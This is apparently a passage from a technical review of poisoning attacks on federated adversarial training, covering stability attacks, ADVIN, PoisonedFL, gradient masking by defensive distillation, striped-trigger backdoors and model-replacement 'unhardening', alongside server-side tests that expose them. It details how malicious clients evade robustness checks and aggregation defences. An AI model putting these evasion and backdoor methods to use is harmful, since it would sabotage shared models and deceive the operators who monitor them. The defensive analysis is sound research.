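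Clean accuracy fell by over 31% with IID data and the stronger of two perturbations, compared with roughly 14% when the malicious devices added random noise to their signals and 5% when they flipped labels. It fell by over 17% with non-IID data, where each malicious device had only three of the ten signal types and could do little harm to the model's handling of the others. The damage grew in proportion to the share of malicious devices. Wang, Sahay and Brinton describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but this seems overstated, since by their formula the stronger one has about 65% of the signal's power.

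The honest devices trained on unaltered signals, so this experiment did not test FAT. The attack would make little sense in FAT, where honest clients also train on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The malicious devices would be following the protocol, though with a weaker method than PGD. The fall in clean accuracy resembles the one that adversarial training usually causes. Wang, Sahay and Brinton did not measure robust accuracy, which may well have risen.

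### Poisoned data in central adversarial training

Other researchers, working with central training on one computer, have looked for changes to training data that do survive adversarial training. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) call these stability attacks and find that the harmful change makes the training data look easier than it is.

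The proof uses a simple model with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct class, and many weak features average only a small amount $\eta$ in that direction. A robust classifier uses the strong feature and ignores the weak ones, since a small perturbation can reverse them. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is 0.02. The attacker moves every feature of the training data by 0.02 towards the correct class, so the weak features now average 0.03. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 can lower this only to 0.01, which still points to the correct class, so the model learns to rely on the weak features. In real test data they average 0.01, and a perturbation of 0.02 lowers this to −0.01, which points to the wrong class. With at least 30,000 such features and moderate noise, robust accuracy falls below 1%.

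If the attacker instead moves the features away from the correct class, as an ordinary adversarial example does, adversarial training in this model still produces the robust classifier. This supports the suspicion that correctly labelled adversarial examples would do little harm to FAT.

The remedy is to train with a larger budget. In the example, 0.03 is enough to cancel the weak features completely. Tao and colleagues prove that a budget of $2\epsilon$ is sufficient for any data. The poisoned image and the test-time adversarial example each lie within $\epsilon$ of the original image, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and training with that budget covers the adversarial example. In practice, Tao and colleagues recommend a budget of 1.5 to 1.75 times $\epsilon$.

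Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, did far more damage in experiments with a larger change to the data. Their method, ADVIN, gives each class a fixed wrong partner, for example the next class in the list. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Perturb each training image so that a source model classifies it as the partner class.
2. Adversarially train the source model to recognise the perturbed images as the partner class.

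The loop ends when the source model misclassifies 99% of the perturbed images. Because that model is adversarially trained, the perturbations contain features that adversarial training doesn't remove. The images keep their correct labels, so a model that trains on them learns to recognise, say, a cat by features of the partner class. Cat images at test time don't have those features. Choosing the wrong class at random had little effect, so the fixed pairing matters.

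On CIFAR-10, ADVIN reduced robust accuracy from 51.71% to 0.57% and clean accuracy from 85.14% to 56.52%. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 27.18% to 11.52%. The perturbations had a budget of 32/255, four times the usual 8/255 for test-time attacks on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the poisoned training data was above 90%, so measuring robustness on that data would have made the model look highly robust.

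There seems to be no test of either attack on FAT, and the results don't transfer easily. ADVIN perturbs every training image, and Tao and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker controls all the training data. In FAT, malicious clients control only their own data, and the honest clients' images would counteract the false features. The limit on how much each image can be changed also matters less in FAT. The limit is meant to keep poisoned images inconspicuous, but the server never sees clients' images, and a malicious client can send whatever parameters it likes. These attacks are more relevant to FAT if an outsider poisons the data that honest clients collect, for instance by publishing altered photographs. The clients would then spread the poison unknowingly, and a rule for detecting unusual updates might not flag any.

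### Newer attacks on federated learning

General poisoning attacks have become stronger since 2020. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out. One reversed the direction of more than 35% of its parameter changes from each round to the next. The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for every parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training. It checks statistically whether the global model is moving in those directions, and sends smaller updates if the server appears to be filtering them out. It requires only fake clients and no knowledge of honest clients' data or updates.

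McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, apply similar feedback to backdoors activated by a trigger. After each round, the malicious client tests whether the new global model has picked up the backdoor. If it hasn't, the client makes its next update look more like an honest one. This raised the backdoor's success rate by 47.07% on average across nine robust aggregation rules and two datasets.

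*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients don't need to communicate. Each one computes an honest update, then pushes it in a harmful direction by an amount estimated from past changes in the global model. With 20% of clients malicious and a trimmed mean as the defence, XFED lowered the global model's clean accuracy by about 15 points on MNIST and 51 on CIFAR-10. An older attack, "A Little Is Enough", lowered it by about 7 and 39 points. On CIFAR-10, the older attack also lowered accuracy by 62 points against a defence called FLAME. These are large losses for an attack that Mouri and colleagues call ineffective in most cases once the server uses a defence.

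No published work appears to have tested any of these three attacks on FAT. PoisonedFL and XFED aim to lower clean accuracy, and the attack in *Stealth by Conformity* targets inputs with a trigger, so we can't infer their effect on robust accuracy from their success rates. The 2020 results look less like a worst case now that attackers have better methods than a fixed $\mu + k\sigma$, but the share of malicious clients in that test was extreme, at 24 out of 51 (47%). Mouri and colleagues consider even 20% difficult to reach, because it would mean compromising 200,000 devices in a system with a million.

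The feedback method would be easy to adapt to FAT because a malicious client receives the global model in every round it joins and can run PGD on it to see whether the last update reduced robustness.

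## Simulations of attacks that make a weak model look robust

A server can detect ordinary poisoning by running projected gradient descent (PGD) on the global model after each round and checking whether robust accuracy has fallen. In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues designed an attack that passes this check. They adapted defensive distillation, a training method originally proposed as a defence against adversarial examples. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had already shown that the method only makes adversarial examples harder to find and doesn't remove them. An attacker can therefore use it to make a weak model look robust.

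### How defensive distillation works

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the class with the highest logit. The temperature never changes which class is most probable, so the predicted label stays the same.

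Distillation means training one network on the outputs of another. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describes the defensive version in four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft" labels. A handwritten 7 might get the label "80% seven, 20% one".
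3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual to compensate. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), by two of the method's inventors, explains that resetting the temperature is meant to make the network more confident. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

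### Why PGD fails on a distilled model

For the usual cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient that PGD follows as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $y$ is the correct class. If the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 and every other class exactly 0, all the terms are zero.

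Suppose the logit for the correct class is 5 higher than the next one in an ordinary network and 500 higher in a distilled network. In the distilled network, the other class then has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or roughly $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient is also zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started and finds no adversarial example. The test then counts the image as robust.

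An attacker who knows about the distillation can divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. The gap between the logits is then 5 again, so the other class has a probability of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, and the gradient points towards that class. The resulting adversarial example also fools the model at its normal temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change the predicted label.

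PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would not stop it. The entries have to round to exactly zero, which happens once the gap between logits exceeds about 100. In Carlini and Wagner's distilled network, the size of the logits varied widely between images (standard deviation 457), so masking probably affects only some images. This is useful to an attacker, because perfect robust accuracy would look suspicious.

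An older attack succeeded on only 0.45% of attempts against a network distilled at a temperature of 100. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, made two other small changes, and got 96.4% success at forcing a chosen wrong label, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their modified attack succeeded slightly less often on an ordinary network (86%), so distillation had added no real protection. In the longer paper, they also found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. However, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits, and they could not explain why. A server checking for this kind of masking should therefore use an attack with many steps.

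Gradients can be masked without soft labels. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made ordinary text classifiers overconfident by changing only the temperature at test time. On a dataset of film reviews, accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, while clean accuracy stayed at 88.96% because temperature doesn't change the predicted class. They also found that some training methods, such as normalising gradients during training, produce the same overconfidence by accident. Detecting masked gradients on the server therefore doesn't prove that anyone masked them on purpose.

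### The 2020 attack on Krum

Krum adopts a single update, so if it picks a malicious client's update, that client sets every parameter in the global model. This matters for distillation, which only works if the parameters fit together.

In the experiments of Zizzo and colleagues, 24 of the 51 clients were malicious. Each malicious client trained a copy of the current global model on its own data at a temperature of 100 and used the trained model to relabel that data with soft labels. It then trained a second copy of the global model on the soft labels, again at a temperature of 100, and sent that copy's parameters to the server. The server used the model at the usual temperature of 1.

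When the malicious clients retrained all the weights, Krum rejected their updates because they were too far from the honest ones. Zizzo and colleagues therefore retrained only the layer with the fewest weights, which can change a lot without adding much to the $L_2$ distance that Krum measures. If 300 weights each change by 0.1, the distance is about 1.7, compared with 100 for a million weights. Changing one layer can be enough to enlarge the logits, since in many networks the logits grow roughly in proportion to the weights of any single layer.

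The large number of malicious clients also helped the attack. With 51 clients and a limit of 24 malicious ones, Krum adds up an update's squared distances to its 25 nearest neighbours. If all 24 malicious clients send the same update, 23 of those distances are zero and only two are to honest clients. By this arithmetic, if honest updates are all equally far from one another, Krum will still select the malicious update when it is up to 3.5 times as far from the honest ones as they are from each other. With only five malicious clients, the figure is about 1.1. Zizzo and colleagues didn't try smaller groups, so their result shows what can happen at the limit of Krum's tolerance but doesn't show that a handful of clients could do the same.

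| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, standard PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, transfer attack (%) | Robust accuracy, scaled logits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 97.41 | 81.82 | not reported | not reported |
| MNIST | Distillation | 88.42 | 81.99 | 12.64 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 85.49 | 70.02 | not reported | not reported |
| Fashion-MNIST | Distillation | 77.33 | 67.41 | 33.74 | 4.19 |

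Under standard PGD, the attacked model's apparent robust accuracy is about the same as the honest model's on MNIST and less than three points lower on Fashion-MNIST. Almost none of this accuracy remains once the attacker scales the logits. Enlarging a robust model's logits would have hidden its few adversarial examples but left it robust, so the retraining must also have destroyed the model's robustness.

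The figures for scaled logits are averages from after the attack had stabilised (15 rounds on MNIST and 100 on Fashion-MNIST), while the PGD figures come from the best round. The two sets of figures therefore don't describe exactly the same model, but this can hardly explain a difference of 82 points on MNIST.

Clean accuracy fell by 9.0 points on MNIST and 8.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which limits how stealthy the attack is. A server that records clean accuracy would detect the fall, though it might not act on it. Zizzo and colleagues (2021) suggest that the server accept a new model if its accuracies are at least 90% of the previous round's. The attacked models had 90.8% and 90.5% of the honest models' clean accuracy, so both would have narrowly passed even if the whole fall had come in one round. A stricter rule would have caught them in that case, but might also have rejected honest rounds in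 which accuracy dipped.

The attack did not work against the trimmed mean or Bulyan. Zizzo and colleagues explain that averaging values around the median removes the fine control over the weights that distillation requires. Many malicious values in a retrained layer are probably too far from the median to be kept, so the server ends up with a mixture of honest and malicious weights that doesn't behave like a distilled model. The explanation is convincing, but the paper gives no figures for the failed attacks, and it describes a situation in which most clients are honest.

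### The 2021 attack with a malicious majority

The coordinate-wise median protects against distillation only while malicious clients are a minority of the clients picked in a round. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo and colleagues simulated a system with 500 clients, 175 (35%) of them malicious. In each round, the server picked a random quorum of five clients and combined their updates with the median, which tolerates two malicious clients out of five. The malicious clients could not choose when to take part, so they waited to attack until the model had nearly converged and a quorum included at least three of them, as often happens with these numbers.

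If three of the five clients are malicious and send the same update, the median equals that update, so they control the whole global model. They no longer have to stay close to the honest updates or limit themselves to one small layer.

In this scenario, the malicious clients pool their data, know which aggregation rule the server uses, and see the honest updates. The server holds 5,000 labelled images that no client trains on, and uses them to measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy under standard PGD.

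One of the two tampered models was defensively distilled. Zizzo and colleagues chose a distillation temperature of 100 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10 so that the model's accuracy under PGD would match an honest model's. By changing the temperature, an attacker can adjust the apparent robust accuracy to whatever the server expects.

The other tampered model had a backdoor. The attacker trained it adversarially, like an honest model, but also trained it to give a wrong label of the attacker's choice to any image with a pattern of faint vertical stripes. The stripes changed pixels by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 6/255 on CIFAR-10, which is within the adversarial training budgets of 0.25 and 8/255. This limit matters because adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget doesn't protect against larger changes anyway, so an attacker who could make them wouldn't need a backdoor.

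| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Apparent robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.78 | 92.03 |
| MNIST | Distilled | 97.23 | 95.22 |
| MNIST | Backdoored | 98.81 | 94.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71 | 40.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 78.35 | 44.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 74.70 | 32.47 |

On CIFAR-10, the distilled model has 5.6 points more clean accuracy and 3.9 points more apparent robust accuracy than the honest one, so a server that relied on these two numbers would choose the distilled model. Its clean accuracy is probably higher because the attacker didn't have to train for real robustness, which usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. On MNIST, the distilled model loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy, much less than the nine points lost in the 2020 attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different budgets and aggregation rules, but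 it fits the idea that the one-layer restriction made the earlier attack visible.

The backdoored CIFAR-10 model's apparent robust accuracy is only 81% of the honest model's, so it would fail the paper's 90% rule if the previous round's model was as good as the honest one. The backdoored MNIST model would pass easily.

The paper doesn't report the true robust accuracy of any of these four tampered models. Measuring it for the distilled models would require running PGD with scaled logits. Zizzo and colleagues did this only for MNIST models that they had altered further to get past certification, a method of proving that a label cannot change. For the backdoored models, the paper doesn't report accuracy on images with the stripes, so it doesn't show how often the backdoor works. The certification results suggest that the tampered models are weaker than the honest ones, but an image that fails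 certification may still have no adversarial example.

This gap is probably harmless for the distilled models. The 2020 results and those of Carlini and Wagner suggest that robust accuracy under scaled logits would be very low, though nobody has published it for a temperature of 25 on CIFAR-10. It is more doubtful that the backdoor works, because the attacker has to train the model both to resist small perturbations and to respond to one of them. Evidence that this worked would have been useful.

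The simulation also does not show what happens in later rounds, when honest clients are in the majority again. For many images, PGD on a distilled model would give these clients little more than random noise to train on. Their training might also have little effect because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights contains the same factors as the gradient with respect to the image, so it too is zero wherever the model is right and extremely confident. Images that the model gets wrong would still produce large gradients, which might quickly undo the distillation. An experiment would be needed to tell which effect is stronger.

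### Tests that would expose a distilled model

The simplest test is to repeat PGD with the logits divided by several different numbers and keep the lowest accuracy. The server doesn't have to know the attacker's temperature. Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. PGD hardly worked at 1, where nearly all entries of the gradient were zero, but estimated robustness much more accurately after rescaling. Raina and colleagues recommend some form of temperature scaling in every evaluation of robustness, and it takes little more compute than running PGD a few extra times.

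A transfer attack doesn't use the suspect model's gradients. The tester makes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the suspect one. In federated adversarial training, the server could make them on the global model from a few rounds earlier. Such examples normally do less harm than PGD on the suspect model itself, because they weren't made for it. If they do more harm, something is wrong with the suspect model's gradients. In the 2020 attack, the transfer examples lowered accuracy on MNIST to 12.64%, compared with 81.99% under standard PGD.

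Transfer attacks still underestimate the damage. On Fashion-MNIST they reduced the distilled model's accuracy to 33.74%, while an attack using scaled logits reduced it to 4.19%. A server operator who used only transfer attacks would know that the PGD figure was false, but might believe that a third of the images were safe. Carlini and Wagner also found that examples transfer less readily to a distilled network than to an ordinary one. They had to make the examples fool the source model by a much wider margin before all of them transferred.

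Croce and Hein's AutoAttack deals with masking by changing the loss. One of its four attacks uses the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 500, 0 and −100, and the first class is correct, the loss is −500/600, or about −0.83. If the logits are 5, 0 and −1, the loss is −5/6, which is the same. Multiplying all the logits by 100 therefore doesn't change the loss, and the loss contains no exponentials that could round to zero. For these reasons, defensive distillation shouldn't be able to hide gradients from an attack that uses this loss.

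In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, the measured robustness of a defence by Atzmon and colleagues depended heavily on the attack, even though nobody had tampered with the model. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. An improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%, so the model looked almost perfectly robust. The same attack with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%. Square Attack, another part of AutoAttack, lowered it to 47.99% without using gradients, by making random changes and keeping those that helped.

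The test would also have to score honest models fairly, and it seems to. AutoAttack measured 44.04% robust accuracy for the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues, who had reported 47.04%. An honest global model should similarly lose a few points, while a distilled one would lose nearly all of its score. That difference is large enough that the server could test a few hundred images instead of thousands, which matters because AutoAttack takes much more computation than plain PGD.

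Neither of the two papers by Zizzo and colleagues reports an AutoAttack result, so this is a prediction. It is fairly safe for ordinary distillation, but less safe if the attacker knows that the server uses AutoAttack and looks for another way to mask the gradients. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not a final one, and their results show why they combined several attacks. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four on the deterministic defences they tested, and was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack.

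Square Attack also has a weakness against overconfident models. It relies on measuring whether a change has raised or lowered the model's scores, and probabilities that have rounded to 0 and 1 don't show this. Raina and colleagues make the same point about text-classifier attacks that use only the predicted probabilities. A server can avoid the problem by running the attack on the logits, since it has the whole model.

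### Why the same tests can miss a backdoor

PGD can miss a backdoor's trigger even when the model doesn't mask its gradients and they correctly describe the loss around an image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the striped trigger is one particular combination of changes to many of them. If the loss rises only when most of the pattern is present, the gradients don't direct PGD's small steps from a random starting point towards it. Adversarial training makes the backdoor harder to detect because it removes most of the other adversarial examples, leaving the model robust in nearly every direction PGD tries.

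If the stripes worked on every image, the true robust accuracy of the backdoored MNIST model would be close to zero, and PGD would have overestimated it by about 94 points. Scaling the logits wouldn't help, since their size isn't the problem, and an attack using the DLR loss would have to find the same narrow pattern by the same kind of search. Transfer attacks wouldn't help either, because other models don't have the backdoor, so examples made on them would contain the stripes only by chance.

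A test designed for backdoors might do better. The stripes are the same on every image, so the server could search for a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images. But this search would miss a distilled model, whose weakness isn't tied to any one pattern. Zizzo and colleagues consider distillation the stronger attack partly because many defences are designed specifically to detect triggers.

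*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In one construction, the model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid digital signature, hidden in very small changes. Finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature. The paper shows that further training by gradient descent need not remove this backdoor. It also notes that an undetectable backdoor in a robust training method would produce a model that looks exactly like a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example.

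These proofs are about a company that trains a whole model for a customer. In federated adversarial training, the server chooses the architecture and malicious clients control only the weights, perhaps for only one round. A pattern of stripes is also much cruder than a digital signature. The theorems rule out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but a server might still detect this one.

The experimental evidence on whether adversarial training still allows backdoors is mixed. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) tested this by adding MNIST images with an "X" as the trigger to the training data. The backdoor worked every time with ordinary training, but on at most 5% of images with PGD adversarial training. The loss on adversarial training examples also rose from 0.09 to 0.41 as the share of poisoned images grew, which could warn defenders of the poisoning. *On the Effectiveness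 of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the outcome depends on which perturbations the training covers. It also cites earlier work by Weng and colleagues in which adversarial training made models memorise triggers more strongly.

In both of these studies, the attacker only supplied bad data and an honest party did the training. Malicious clients in federated learning train their own models and can continue until the backdoor works. When they hold a majority of the quorum, the median passes their model on unchanged. Adversarial training's protection against poisoned MNIST images may therefore not hold in this setting. The figures for striped images that are missing from the 2021 paper would settle this.

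## Simulations of adversarial robustness unhardening

In adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU), a few malicious clients replace the robust global model with an ordinary one, which does well on unaltered images and fails on perturbed ones. Zizzo and colleagues built their distilled and backdoored models to pass a robustness test with projected gradient descent (PGD), but ARU attackers do not try to pass it. Kim and colleagues presented ARU at a NeurIPS workshop on backdoors in December 2023. Their extended paper, released in June 2025, adds two datasets and a gradual version of the attack.

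In the experiments, the attackers first obtain a non-robust model with good clean accuracy, which Kim and colleagues call $R$, and then make the server adopt it, rather than directly solving the optimisation problem that defines ARU. The list of experimental settings gives no value for $H$, the limit on clean loss, so clean accuracy has to serve as the measure of stealth.

### Replacing the global model

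The method for making the server adopt $R$, called model replacement, is older than ARU. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced it for trigger backdoors in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). It works because a plain average does not limit the size of an update.

Suppose 40 clients have equal weight. $G$ is the current global model and $U_i$ is the model that client $i$ uploads. The server computes

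$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}(U_i - G)$$

When training has nearly converged, honest clients barely change the model they receive, so $U_i - G$ is close to zero for 39 of the 40 clients. Only the attacker's term is left. The attacker wants $G_{\text{new}} = R$, which requires $\frac{1}{40}(U - G) = R - G$, and therefore uploads

$$U = 40(R - G) + G$$

Suppose a single weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in $R$. The attacker uploads $40 \times 0.03 + 0.50 = 1.70$, the other 39 clients upload 0.50, and the average is $21.2/40 = 0.53$. If five clients collude, each multiplies the difference by only 8 instead of 40 and uploads 0.74. With the other 35 clients uploading 0.50, the average is again 0.53.

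With unequal weights, the factor is the inverse of the attacker's share. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives this general form, in which a client with a fifth of the data multiplies the difference by five. For an attacker that doesn't know its share, Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor a little each round and measuring how well the backdoor works. An ARU attacker could do the same by running PGD on each new global model. A factor that is too small still moves the global model part of the way to $R$. With 40 equally weighted clients, for example, a factor of 20 moves it halfway.

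The weak point in the derivation is the assumption that honest clients don't move the model. If they do, the server ends up with $R$ plus the average of their changes. In the example, if each honest client lowers the weight by 0.01, the result is about 0.52 instead of 0.53. Kim and colleagues' exact formula subtracts the honest changes, but an attacker would have to know them before the round ends, so the working version leaves them out. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that honest changes did not cancel out during training in its experiments, so its attacker used an adjustable factor between 1 and the number of clients. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, replacement can work in any round but works better near convergence.

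A single attacker among 40 also sends an update 40 times as large as the difference between $R$ and $G$, which is hard to miss if the server looks at individual updates. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, calls plain scaling naive because many defences clip updates, shrinking any that exceed a set size. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) also considers scaling difficult in practice, and attributes this to privacy protection. That is true of differentially private training, which limits scaling by clipping each contribution. But secure aggregation on its own would make a scaled update harder to spot, because it hides the size of each update from the server.

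### Results with a ready-made model

In the workshop paper's one-shot test, Kim and colleagues gave the attacker a suitable $R$, a model trained with ordinary FedAvg and no adversarial training. One client then performed model replacement against a server that used plain averaging. The global model was a MobileNetV2, a small image network designed for phones. Training lasted 200 rounds on non-IID data, with 40 to 50 clients. The last row for each dataset shows a model that five colluding clients made themselves.

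| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 83.9 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | FAT | 78.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FAT after ARU, ready-made $R$ | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FAT after ARU, extracted $R$ | 66.7 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 53.9 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAT | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAT after ARU, ready-made $R$ | 53.8 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAT after ARU, extracted $R$ | 34.0 | 12.0 |

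When the attacker has a ready-made FedAvg model $R$, the attacked model scores within one point of FedAvg on every measure. This is expected, because the attack replaces the global model with $R$. The test therefore confirms the algebra and shows that honest updates late in training are small enough to ignore. It shows much less about how hard the attack would be for real clients, who have no such model to upload. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call it unreasonable to assume that the attacker has one.

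The 2025 figures show a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, the honest FAT model had 80.5% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy, compared with 85.0% and 0.4% after the attack. The server's operator would see clean accuracy rise by 4.5 points while the model misclassified nearly every perturbed image.

The honest model's robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower than in the paper's 2023 version, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher. The most likely reason is that the test was harder. In the 2023 version, even the FedAvg model kept 15.4% accuracy under attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured zero for ordinary federated training on the same dataset, using more PGD steps and a different perturbation budget. It's safer to compare models within each version than between the two.

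### Extracting a non-robust model from a robust one

Malicious clients in federated adversarial training (FAT) need a non-robust model, but they receive a robust one every round. Because a handful of clients has little data for training a model from scratch, Kim and colleagues have them start from the global model and train the robustness out of it. Neural networks tend to lose an old skill quickly when they train on something that conflicts with it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

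In the workshop version, the colluding clients run a small private federation alongside the real one:

1. Each colluder takes a copy of the current global model.
2. It perturbs its own images with PGD and labels each one with the wrong class that the model now assigns to it.
3. The colluders train on these images and update their model jointly, for a set number of rounds.
4. They scale up the difference between their model and the current global model and upload the result together.

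Step 2 is adversarial training in reverse. If PGD has perturbed an image of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog, an honest client would train the model to label the image "cat", while a colluder trains it to label the image "dog", which reinforces the mistake.

Five clients out of 40 did this for 50 rounds. As the table shows, the result was even less robust than FedAvg, at 6.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with 15.4%. Kim and colleagues think training on mislabelled images leaves the decision boundary weaker than ordinary training does. They also found that robustness disappeared within a few rounds.

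Clean accuracy fell by 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.4 points on CIFAR-100, more than the "slight" loss the ARU paper describes. The attacked models kept 85% and 70% of the honest models' clean accuracy, so both would fail the 90% rule that Zizzo and colleagues proposed in 2021. Judged by ARU's own objective, the extraction raised the worst-case loss but did poorly at keeping the clean loss low.

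The 2025 version fixes this by changing the data partway through. At first, perturbed images make up 30% of the colluders' data on CIFAR-100 and 50% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. After five rounds, the colluders switch to unaltered data only. The mislabelled images destroy the robustness within the first few rounds, and ordinary training then restores clean accuracy without bringing the robustness back.

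Kim and colleagues found that, across the datasets, the extracted model's clean accuracy generally rose with the number of malicious clients, while its robust accuracy was low regardless. Attackers need very little data to destroy robustness but a lot to train a model that classifies ordinary images well, and five clients out of 40 hold only about an eighth of the data. Even a small group can therefore destroy the model's robustness, but the model it sends the server may have visibly worse clean accuracy. Attackers who control more clients get a better $R$ and need a smaller scaling factor for each client.

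Extraction failed on FakeNewsNet, a set of news articles that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop had rated true or false. Models tended to degenerate to 50% accuracy, no better than chance. With only two classes, every perturbed article gets the opposite label from the nearly identical original, so the network is probably trained on contradictory examples. The colluders instead trained a new model from scratch. Three of the 20 clients were enough because the classifier was small and its input had relatively few dimensions. This suggests that extraction matters most for large models, which a few clients can't train well on their own.

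### A gradual version

A trimmed mean or median greatly weakens the one-shot attack, so Kim and colleagues also developed a version that moves the global model towards $R$ over many rounds. It multiplies the attacker's update by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$U = \gamma\beta(R - G) + G$$

Here $\gamma$ is the full-replacement factor, which is 8 for each of five attackers among 40 equal clients. If honest clients did nothing, the global model would move a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining distance to $R$ in each round. With $\beta = 0.1$, about 35% of the initial distance would be left after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

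The uploads become much less conspicuous. With five attackers and $\beta = 0.1$, each attacker multiplies the difference between $R$ and the global model by 0.8, so its upload is closer to the global model than $R$ is. The 2026 paper *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* calls attacks over several rounds realistic because they need no privileged access to the system, and calls model replacement near convergence less realistic.

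But a slow attack gives honest clients time to respond. Once the model has lost some robustness, their adversarial training produces larger updates that push it back, and the assumption of near-zero honest updates fails. A simplified calculation shows what this does. Suppose the honest clients move the model a fraction $h$ of the way back to the robust model in each round while the attackers move it a fraction $\beta$ of the way to $R$. The two effects balance when the model has covered

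$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + h}$$

of the distance from the robust model to $R$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, that is 75%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is only 50%, so an attacker who is too cautious may never get all the way. Real training doesn't follow straight lines like this, but the conflict between stealth and strength is real. Kim and colleagues write that the attackers must estimate the honest updates and counteract them, although the formula they give for the gradual attack has no term for this. They also point out an advantage for the attacker, since malicious updates stand out less when honest ones are no longer close to zero.

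A gradual attack could also evade detection by a server that tests robustness only against the previous round. The 90% rule allows robust accuracy to fall by a tenth each round, so it could drop from 42.7% to about 5% after twenty rounds without breaking the rule. To catch this, the server would also have to compare each model with the best earlier one.

#### Between the robust and the non-robust model

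The gradual attack passes through models that lie between the robust model and $R$, and the server has to accept each of them. This could easily fail, because averaging the weights of two networks that learned the same task in different ways may produce a network that is bad at everything. The server would then detect a collapse in clean accuracy halfway through the attack.

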